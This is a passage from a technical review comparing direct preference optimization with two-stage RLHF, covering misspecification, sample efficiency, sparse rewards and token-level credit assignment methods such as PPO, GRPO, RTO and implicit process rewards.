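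| Many | 90% | 0 | 1.91 |
| No | 50% | 0 | 1.43 |
| Yes | 10% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Blue | 1% | 0 | 0.06 |

A reward model can fit every label with a single number, the 2 points it gives for "thanks". The policy needs a different value for each first word, and these values depend on the reference policy as well as the reward. If another reference policy followed "Blue" with "thanks" 90 percent of the time, the value of "Blue" would rise to 1.91 even though the reward was the same.

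If the reference policy picks the four first words equally often, the best policy picks "Many" 49 percent of the time, "No" 31 percent, "Yes" 12 percent and "Blue" 8 percent. DPO has to learn these proportions from the labels, so it uses the labels for both jobs of credit assignment. Two-stage RLHF has the same target proportions but uses the labels only to learn the reward. Its reinforcement learning stage then finds the proportions by sampling replies and scoring them with the reward model, which takes computing time but no labels.

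The example probably exaggerates the difficulty. A policy normally starts as a copy of the reference policy, so it already contains the probability of each continuation in some form, and a large network may need few labels to use it. Shi and colleagues conclude only that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right function. They note that a 2022 system by Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion.

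### When both models can represent the same functions

The sum of a response's token log-probabilities can serve as a reward, as DPO's log-ratio does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward class contains exactly the functions that policies can express in this way, two-stage RLHF and fitting the policy directly to the labels return the same policy. This holds however few labels there are and whatever behaviour they cover. The proof assumes that both methods find their exact optimum. The version for DPO, which includes a reference policy, also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policies.

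Both methods fit the function that makes the labels most probable, and rewriting a function in another form doesn't change how well it fits. In the two-word example, the single number for "thanks" and the long list of token probabilities describe the same ranking of replies. DPO's harder-looking target therefore puts it at a disadvantage only if the reward class and the policy class differ in what they can represent, or if training on limited data favours some functions over others that fit equally well.

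### When a model cannot represent its target

Shi and colleagues compare learning a reward first with learning the policy directly when the model classes are too limited to represent the true reward or the best policy, assuming unlimited labels. Several of their examples use three responses, A, B and C. The true reward is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. A policy's score is its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy splits its choices almost entirely between A and B, and scores 0.96.

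Now restrict a model so that its score for C always lies halfway between its scores for A and B. This happens in a linear model if C's features are the average of the other two. Such a model can't put C below both A and B. The restriction can apply to the reward model, to the policy (whose scores are log-ratios to the reference policy), or to both. Working the example through at $\beta = 0.1$ gives these results:

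| | Reward model unrestricted | Reward model restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unrestricted | Tie: both score 0.96 | DPO wins, 0.96 to 0.67 |
| Policy restricted | Two-stage RLHF wins, 0.89 to 0.67 | Tie at 0.67 under the same restriction; otherwise either can win |

The labels that rank A above C push a restricted policy towards A as hard as the labels that rank B above C push it towards B, so DPO ends up in the middle and picks each response a third of the time. Two-stage RLHF has learned all three rewards, so it can make B very unlikely and choose A nearly always. Because C's log-ratio lies between those of A and B, pushing B far down lowers C too. DPO doesn't find this solution because it is trained to match the preferences, and a policy that almost never picks B matches them badly.

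Geometrically, the possible reward differences among three responses form a plane, and the restricted policies cover only a line in it. DPO picks the point on that line that best explains the labels, which need not be the policy with the highest reward. *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026), which Shi and colleagues cite as concurrent work, gives a geometric account of DPO's shortcomings as a way of estimating rewards.

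Collecting new preference labels during training doesn't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a variant with larger rewards, an online version of DPO still ends at the equal split, even with a sampling scheme that other researchers designed to bring DPO closer to the true objective.

If only the reward model is restricted, DPO does better instead. The reward model that best fits the labels gives all three responses the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO fits the labels exactly and finds the best policy. This supports the objection that a weak reward model can lose information that DPO would have kept. In this case, the reward model loses the labels' clear evidence that C is the worst response, and further optimization cannot recover it.

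When the reward and policy models are restricted in different ways, which method does better can be a matter of luck. Suppose the reward model can only give A a score of 0.1, C 0 and B −0.1. It is wrong about B, but it moves the policy towards A, and two-stage RLHF scores 0.73 against DPO's 0.67. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a more expressive reward class makes two-stage RLHF do worse.

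Online DPO can beat both offline methods even under the same restrictions. In one example, the rewards are 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, $\beta = 1$, and there is a limit on how far the policy may favour A over B. Offline DPO and two-stage RLHF both score about 15.6, while online DPO scores about 20.3. But online DPO received new labels on its own responses and two-stage RLHF didn't, so the result supports collecting new labels, not skipping the reward model.

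Shi and colleagues checked the pattern on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted. It lost when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was too. These results fit the table, but in the runs meant to have an unrestricted reward model, two-stage RLHF used the harmlessness scorer itself instead of a learned reward model. Its win shows the benefit of having the right reward but doesn't test how hard that reward is to learn.

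### Fewer features, fewer labels

With limited labels, the number of parameters starts to matter. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the true reward is linear in $d_R$ features and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalization. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two methods fall short of the highest possible reward by

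$$\text{two-stage RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

plus a term for each that grows with $\beta$, because the KL penalty holds the policy back.

Suppose the reward needs 100 features and the policy 10,000, and there are a million comparisons. Nika and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO, which is 0.1 here. The shortfall is then about 0.01 for two-stage RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1 as the number of comparisons grows, DPO's term shrinks faster than the RLHF term and matches it at about 100 million comparisons. If the reward and the policy need the same number of features and $\beta$ is set as suggested, the two terms are equal. The advantage of two-stage RLHF in this analysis comes entirely from the assumption that the reward has fewer features.

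Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that isn't linear in the features. In that case, two-stage RLHF has an extra error that more labels can't remove. DPO's extra error is multiplied by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ reduces it. But a smaller $\beta$ also increases $d_P/(\beta n)$, so DPO needs more labels to benefit.

### A sparse reward

Shi and colleagues look for a gap even when both models have the same number of features, $d$, and neither is misspecified. They use a task with two tokens, $a$ and $b$, in which only $k$ of the $d$ features of the first token carry reward directly:

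$$\frac{r^*(a, b)}{\beta} = \psi_1(a, b) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, \psi_j(a)$$

Here $\psi$ is the vector of features, and $\psi_j$ is its $j$-th entry. The weight vector $\mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}} = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$ has only $k$ non-zero entries. The reward at the second step depends only on the first feature, which the construction makes depend on all the features of $a$ through a second weight vector, $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dense}}$. A reward model needs to learn only $\mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}}$ for the first token. But the value of the first token includes the reward expected from the second, so DPO needs to learn $\mathbf{r}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathbf{r}_{\text{dense}}$, which generally has no zero entries.

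Statistical methods can exploit zeros in a reward's parameters. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves the rates for sparse rewards that Shi and colleagues use. The error below is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two responses in a pair. The last column omits all constants and takes $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

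| Method | Rate | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |
| Reward model, limited to $k$ features | $k \log d / n$ | 0.00007 |
| Reward model, efficient version | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.008 |

The reward model limited to $k$ features has an error about 14 times smaller than DPO's, but finding it generally means trying all of the roughly $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of 10 features out of 1,000. The efficient version replaces the search with a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. Shi and colleagues prove a rate for it that is about eight times worse than DPO's.

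More labels don't change this. The lower bound for DPO, under which no estimator can do better than order $d/n$, formally requires $n$ to be of order $d^2 \log d$, or about 7 million comparisons. The million in the example meets only the looser condition of $d^2$ in the informal statement. The efficient reward model's rate is better than $d/n$ only when $n$ is below $d^2/(k \log d)$, or about 14,500 comparisons, so these rates give it no proven advantage anywhere the lower bound holds. It may still do better in practice, since its rate is only an upper bound on its error. An ordinary fit of the reward model also achieves $d/n$.

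Yao and colleagues prove a rate of $k \log d / n$ for the efficient version, but only if the compared responses differ enough in every direction that matters, meaning that certain averages of squared feature differences are at least ½. In the task of Shi and colleagues, all such averages are of order $1/d$, which is about 0.001 in the example, so the proof of the faster rate doesn't apply.

The result for the final policies is also narrow. Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF with the exhaustive search falls short of the best policy by at most order $\sqrt{k d \log d / n}$, and that DPO can fall short by at least order $d^2/n$. In the example, the DPO bound applies only from about 7 million comparisons and is larger than the RLHF bound only up to about 14.5 million. This range widens with more features.

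Shi and colleagues also fix the second token's parameter at its true value for both models, which favors the reward model. The reward model doesn't have to learn the contribution of $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dense}}$, because it is already in the second token's features. In the policy, that contribution is the same for every possible $b$ and cancels when the probabilities of the second token are made to sum to one, so DPO has to learn it through the first token. This advantage does come from generating text token by token, but features that already contain the difficult part of the reward may be rare. The theorems also cover only two tokens and linear features, and the comparisons use only responses in which the second token repeats the first.

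The gap disappears in the linear bandit, a simpler model that treats the whole response as one action. If the reward is $\beta\, \theta^\top \psi(y)$ and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(\theta^\top \psi(y))$, both methods estimate the same $\theta$ and need the same number of labels. Any sparsity in the reward is also present in the policy. The argument therefore applies only to policies that make several decisions in a row, which is the case in most tasks where credit assignment matters.

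As evidence that real rewards are sparse, Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yao and colleagues froze a language model with a billion parameters and trained only the final layer of a reward model. Penalizing the weights improved accuracy by at least 3 percent, and the fitted layer used 4 to 8 percent of its 2,048 features. However, the penalty was weaker with more data, and the layer used more features with 3,200 comparisons than with 800, so the share of features used partly reflects the strength of the penalty. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network, the penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9 percent.

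Shi and colleagues tested sample efficiency on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either with DPO or as a reward model that outputs a single number. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't test its explanation, since nobody knows whether the rewards behind these labels are sparse. They also compared only how well the two predict preferences, not the policies they would lead to.

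### Is checking easier than generating?

The equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues suggests a sharper experiment: make the two routes as similar as possible and see whether any gap remains. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, they trained Pythia language models to summarize posts, using the same human comparisons and the same starting model for DPO and for the reward model. To keep the optimizer the same, they also used DPO's loss in the second stage. For each post, they sampled 25 summaries from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst as a new comparison. (They call this online DPO, but unlike the online DPO of Shi and colleagues, it gets no new labels from the judge.)

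The two-stage version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. The gap stayed about the same with fewer comparisons. Further training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same labels.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. A second pass of DPO over the data didn't close it, so extra training steps alone didn't explain it. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimization easier. The reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the summaries in the data came from a single model, so the improvement didn't depend on more varied training data.

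The models did differ in how well they predicted preferences. A reward model that scored whole summaries did best on held-out comparisons. A model that had to build its score from token log-probabilities did worse, and adding DPO's reference policy lowered its accuracy further. The models ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many samples. Restricting the score to token probabilities therefore seems to reduce accuracy even on familiar data, where the equivalence theorem implies there should be no difference.

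Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that checking a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a simple reward is easy to find even if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In a maze, for example, a model can learn the reward just from seeing that runs which reach the goal without going through a wall beat all others. Learning the policy from labels requires comparisons that reveal the right direction at every square.

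If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. Two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which require little planning, and the two-stage version improved on DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. The second replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a summary written by a person. A reward model can't calculate this score without knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows the human summary can copy it. The two-stage version gave no improvement in this experiment.

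These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and a reward model that can't see the human summary is probably inaccurate, which would make it useless whether or not generating summaries was hard. The finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well is better evidence that the reward for ordinary summaries is simple. The ROUGE-L test also bears directly on the case where a true reward produced the labels, because its labels came from a known formula. The existence of a true reward did not help the reward model when that reward was hard to learn.

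### A different reason why implicit rewards do worse

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO's implicit reward can rank responses correctly without the model learning to produce the good ones. This counts against one version of the argument about checking and generating, which holds that the implicit reward ranks responses poorly because the same model has to learn both tasks. An implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer could rank answers perfectly and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of producing one.

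They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. After training on comparisons of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. The model with the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

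This removes one explanation for the poor accuracy of implicit rewards, but it is little help to anyone using DPO, who needs a good policy. The Hamiltonian policy was useless for finding routes despite its nearly perfect implicit reward. Two-stage RLHF might have failed as well, since the policy would have to sample a correct route by chance during reinforcement learning before the reward model could reward it.

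Razin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how each model calculates its score. An ordinary reward model computes the score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, so training that raises the score of one response may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

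They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary reward model was usually more accurate on new responses of the same kind, and on paraphrases and translations of those responses. On mathematics and code, which neither model had trained on, the implicit reward did as well or better. This result is hard to explain if the policy is simply harder to learn, but it is consistent with the implicit reward relying too heavily on wording.

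The explanation also applies only to text. A robot arm's movements have no obvious equivalent of a paraphrase, so sensitivity to wording can't explain why methods with a reward model mostly did better than CPL and IPL on the Meta-World tasks when labels were scarce. The argument about values applies to these tasks, at least when the labels come from summed rewards, because a robot's policy also has to account for what happens after each action.

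## Credit for single tokens in language models

The reward models in the robot experiments scored every step, but in two-stage RLHF for language models, the reward model usually scores only the complete response. PPO needs a reward at every token. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) explains that common implementations therefore put the whole score on the last token. The other tokens get only the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Such a reward model does not split a judgment into step rewards, so any credit for single tokens has to come from the training algorithm.

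### One reply, three treatments

In the earlier example of two-word replies, a reply earns 2 if its second word is "thanks" and 0 otherwise. Suppose training starts from the reference policy, which follows "Yes" with "thanks" only 10 percent of the time, and the first sample is "Yes thanks". "Yes" was a poor choice, and the reply scores 2 only because the policy then sampled an unlikely second word.

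PPO uses a critic to estimate the expected score at each point in the reply. Without the KL penalty, the expected score is 0.76 before the first word, 0.2 after "Yes" and 2 after "thanks". With these exact values, the advantage is −0.56 for "Yes" and +1.80 for "thanks". In practice, the critic has to learn the values from finished replies, and PPO usually blends its estimates with the final outcome, so "Yes" also gets some credit for the final score.

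Group-based methods drop the critic and sample several replies to the same prompt. From each reply's score, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average score of the other replies. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If "Yes thanks" scores 2 and the other three replies score 2, 0 and 0, "Yes thanks" gets 1.33 from RLOO and 1 from GRPO. Under either method, both words get the same credit as the whole reply.

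DPO has no score to distribute, but after training we can compute a number for each word, the log-ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. With unlimited labels from this reward and $\beta = 1$, the numbers are −0.73 and +1.51.

| Treatment | "Yes" | "thanks" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with an accurate critic | −0.56 | +1.80 |
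| RLOO, group of four | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| GRPO, group of four | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| DPO's log-ratios after ideal training | −0.73 | +1.51 |

Averaging over samples corrects the group methods' apparent error on "Yes", as it does for SPO. Replies that start with "Yes" score 0.2 on average, so RLOO's average advantage for the word is 0.2 − 0.76 = −0.56, the same as the critic's. Giving every token equal credit adds noise, which grows with the length of the response.

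The token-level rewards implied by DPO describe the trained policy, not the updates during training. Each update gives equal weight to every token in the preferred response. If "Yes thanks" is preferred to "Many apologies", DPO raises the probability of "Yes" and lowers that of "Many", even if those words weren't the reason for the preference. Other comparisons then have to correct the mistake.

### What DPO's numbers measure

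DPO's original derivation treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it again with each token as an action. For the best policy under a token reward $r$,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $s'$ is the same text with token $a$ added, and $V^*$ is the best achievable value with the KL penalty included. In the example, "Yes" has no reward of its own but lowers this value from 1.23 to 0.49, which gives −0.73.

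The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, a shaped version of the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the best policy for any token reward. With enough labels on every possible response, its log-ratios would therefore give each token the correct credit.

Rafailov and colleagues give a set of examples as evidence that this happens in practice. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed mainly at the errors. They present this as an early sign that needs a larger study.

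Rafailov and colleagues also tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. If the log-probabilities carry information about value, searching for probable responses should find better ones. Using five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent. Using more lowered the win rate and made the summaries much longer, which they interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

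*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, draws a stronger conclusion: any preference-trained model already contains credit information, perhaps as a "free" byproduct. The mathematics doesn't support this, as a related result shows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define a response's reward as $r_\theta(y) = \beta \log [\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ and prove that, for every partial response,

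$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})} \exp\!\big(r_\theta(y)/\beta\big)$$

The left side adds up the token scores so far. The right side is an average of $r_\theta$ over the ways the reference policy might finish the response, weighted towards those with the highest scores. The equation holds for any two language models, whatever the training loss and even if they are untrained, because it only uses the fact that probabilities sum to one. It therefore guarantees only that the token scores agree with the model's own score for the response, and that score may be wrong.

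An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that DPO's log-ratios can be poor scores for single tokens. After DPO training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, a model became their best judge of other models' solutions, but its own accuracy on such problems fell from 45.2 to 25.8 percent. If the log-ratios had been close to the true advantages for every token, the policy would have been close to optimal, so they must have been badly wrong for some of the tokens it chose. This fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that a model can rank responses well without learning to produce good ones.

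Two smaller results are consistent with this. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) plotted DPO's token scores for a pair of answers to a number-ordering question and found them imprecise, while its own variant gave more reward to the decisive words "descending order". *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the scores during training and found only limited overlap between the top-scoring fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the top-scoring fifth at the end. In a separate run of the paper's own method, which learns a weight for each token, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6 percent, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

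### Spreading one score over the response

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the ordinary reward model and extract more from it than its score. Reward models are usually transformers, which compute attention weights that control how much each token contributes to the next layer. Chan and colleagues take the weights from the last layer at the moment when the model produces its score $R$, average them over the layer's attention heads, and scale them to sum to one. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight of token $t$, the token gets

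$$\hat r_t = b\, \alpha_t R + (1-b)\, R \cdot \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the last token}]$$

where $b$ sets how much of the score to spread. The token rewards always add up to $R$, so, as with SPO's equal division, the best policy doesn't change.

The experiment compared three ways to divide $R$ among a response's tokens: by attention weights, evenly, and by the standard method, which puts all of it on the last token. The algorithm, the KL penalty and each response's total score were the same in all three. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 percent intervals.

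| Task | Attention weights | Last token only | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On dialogue, the uniform split achieved 86 percent of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered, so most of the benefit there came from giving PPO some reward throughout the response. Chan and colleagues found that denser rewards greatly reduced the critic's errors, and that with long reviews the standard method often became unstable while all the dense versions stayed stable. In a separate test with a language model as judge, the attention-trained dialogue model beat the standard one 69 percent of the time, but this test did not include the uniform split.

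The film review task gives better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Dividing the reward by attention weights reached the standard method's best average reward in fewer than half the steps, while dividing it evenly did worse than the standard method. When Chan and colleagues took the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model, the advantage disappeared. The reward in this task came from a classifier trained to recognize positive reviews. A few emotional words may determine much of the classifier's score, which would make the right tokens unusually easy to find.

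Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. A false statement in an otherwise good answer still receives credit, and may receive a lot if the reward model attends to it. *RED* (2024) avoids this by scoring the response after each token and using the change in score, which can be negative, as that token's reward. The reward model then has to score unfinished text, although it is usually trained only on complete responses. RED improved on PPO and RLOO with sparse rewards in question answering and summarization.

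*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a third kind of information from the reward model, its gradients, to estimate how the score would respond to a change at each position. It then gives more weight in GRPO to token updates that should raise the score. Attention weights, prefix scores and gradients are available only from a fitted model, not from a judge who just names the better response. These methods are therefore a real argument for reward models, as long as the extra signal is accurate.

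### DPO's token scores as rewards for PPO

Zhong and colleagues combine the two routes in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a policy $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ with DPO, then discard it as a policy and use its log-ratios as rewards for PPO:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

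The first term is DPO's credit for the token, and the second is the usual KL penalty on the policy $\pi$ being trained. The last token also gets the score from an ordinary reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

A search problem motivates the method. A learner wants to find the response that an expert policy $\pi^*$ is most likely to write. For each response it tries, it sees either the log-probability of the whole response or that of each token. If there are $A$ possible tokens and $H$ positions, a learner with only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses. With token scores, it can rule out every response that begins with an improbable prefix.

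Suppose a response has ten tokens, each chosen from two options, and the expert writes one particular response at least half the time. A learner given only whole-response scores could need to try all 1,024 responses. With token scores, it can discard any prefix whose probability falls below one half. Zhong and colleagues give a bound of $A^{\xi+1}$ attempts, where $A$ is the number of possible tokens and the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. The bound here is 4, but it seems to count prefixes of only one length. An unlucky learner could choose one wrong token at each new position and need about ten attempts. Multiplying the bound by the response length, $H$, corrects this and gives 40, which is still far below 1,024.

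The argument explains why token scores would be valuable, but it assumes the learner already has them. RTO has to infer them from comparisons of whole responses. The theory of outcome supervision also shows that learning from total scores need not be exponentially harder than learning from token scores when the data has good coverage.

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares responses to a set of prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length, and the Arena-Hard scores correct for style.

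| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO, a direct method without a reference policy | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO, score on the last token | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards collected at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards on the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, with the total reset to the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

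RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and matched it with about an eighth of the data, but the two setups differed in several ways. RTO used the DPO model's scores and a reward model with 1 billion parameters, while PPO used a reward model with 8 billion.

The variants of RTO are more informative. Moving all the rewards to the last token leaves every response's total unchanged, but it lowered performance by 5.9 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other. To test whether DPO's scores helped by changing the totals, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of DPO's token scores from the final reward (last row), so the scores could only move credit within the response. Performance stayed about the same, so the benefit came from how the reward was distributed across tokens, not from a better judgment of the whole response.

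These experiments don't show that DPO put the credit on the right tokens, because they don't compare its scores with an equal split of the same total. The dialogue result of Chan and colleagues makes that an obvious control to include. Either that comparison or one with DPO's scores shuffled among the tokens would show how much the placement of the scores matters.

### Implicit process rewards

In mathematics, people often want process rewards, which are scores for each step of a solution, but these are expensive to collect. Math-Shepherd, a standard automatic method, labels a step by sampling several continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. Yuan and colleagues get step scores from labels on complete solutions by adding the log-ratios of the tokens in each step.

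The paper used 33,000 mathematics instructions with eight solutions each. The known answers determined which solutions were correct, so the labels came from a true reward, but only for the final result. The paper then tested the scores with best-of-N selection, in which a separate model writes 4, 16 or 64 solutions and the reward model picks the one whose worst step scores highest. Across three solution-writing models, the implicit reward trained with DPO picked a correct solution 50.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.8 percent for the paper's own version of Math-Shepherd. Using the starting model's log-probabilities as the scores gave 45.8 percent.

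The result shows that labels on complete solutions can produce a useful reward model with much less computing. Math-Shepherd took at least 40 times as much computing to prepare and train as the implicit model trained with DPO. The result doesn't show that accurate credit for steps caused the gain, because the ordinary outcome reward models in the comparison had different training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model didn't improve it, but those labels are noisy. The experiment also used the models to select finished solutions, so it didn't test whether the step scores help a policy learn.

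PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, applies the idea during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the implicit reward model with outcome labels as training proceeds. The policy's advantage combines the resulting process rewards with the outcome reward, using a leave-one-out baseline as in RLOO. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts this approach to agents that take several actions in a task. It scores each action and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. It also handles tasks whose outcomes aren't simply right or wrong, which PRIME can't.

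Adding process rewards to the outcome reward is riskier than redistributing a fixed score, because it changes the totals. According to the survey, summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors, and a model can learn to exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. PURE, another method in the survey, therefore uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Steps up to the worst one receive that minimum, and later steps contribute nothing.

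### What PPO's lead over DPO can tell us

PPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in the table above, by 2.1 and 3.0 points. PPO's critic may not be the reason, because the two methods also differ in their data and in their source of scores.

PPO trains on fresh responses from the current policy, while DPO reuses a fixed set. This difference could put PPO ahead even if both methods treated tokens identically. In the summarization experiment of Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, the two-stage version did better even though it updated the policy with DPO's loss, so a method can lead without assigning credit to tokens more finely.

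The quality of the reward model is a separate factor. An ordinary reward model may judge new responses better than DPO's implicit reward, for reasons that Razin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues investigate, but a poor one can remove PPO's advantage. The result also depends on which direct method PPO is compared with. SimPO beat PPO by 6.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost by 1.7 on Arena-Hard.

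To isolate the effect of credit assignment, an experiment has to hold fixed how the data is collected and the total score of each response. The RTO variants and the attention experiments do this, and in both the timing of rewards affected learning. Only Chan and colleagues also tested which tokens should get the reward. They found a clear benefit on film reviews, a small one on dialogue and no detectable benefit on summaries. Both experiments test ways of using a reward model that has already been fitted. Neither includes a direct method with the same fresh responses and the same judge, so they can't show that a reward model's credit assignment gives it an advantage over training directly on the comparisons.

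### Pairwise judgments without a fitted reward model

Some recent methods keep GRPO's groups but replace the scores with comparisons. According to Yu, these include Pref-GRPO for training image generators, and ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO for training language-model agents. A judge compares the responses in a group, and each response's results against the others determine its advantage. In the two-word example, "Yes thanks" ties with the other reply that ends in "thanks" and beats the remaining two. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, its average is 0.67, and both words get that advantage.

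Yu proves that win rates depend only on the order of the outcomes, so stretching or compressing the scale does not affect them. GRPO, which uses scores, adjusts only for a change of origin or unit within a group. If four responses score 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of 1.41, the same as it would for scores of 0, 50, 50 and 100. This turns a tiny and possibly meaningless difference into a strong signal. Comparisons help with this problem only if the judge can declare a tie, because a judge who must always name a winner also produces a strong signal.

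These methods train online without a fitted reward model, but they assign credit only to whole responses or trajectories. Judging the whole more accurately doesn't identify the faulty token. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) illustrates the problem with a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Because the query also earns other rewards, a group-based method rewards every token in it, including those for the wrong column.

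The paper's solution uses the information behind each reward, such as the result of running the query. The policy computes the probability of each token in the response twice, once with the information for all the rewards in its context and once with one reward's information removed. The tokens whose probabilities change most get most of that reward's credit. In the example, the tokens for the selected column then get most of the penalty. As with attention weights, the credit for each token comes from a source other than the judgment of the whole response.

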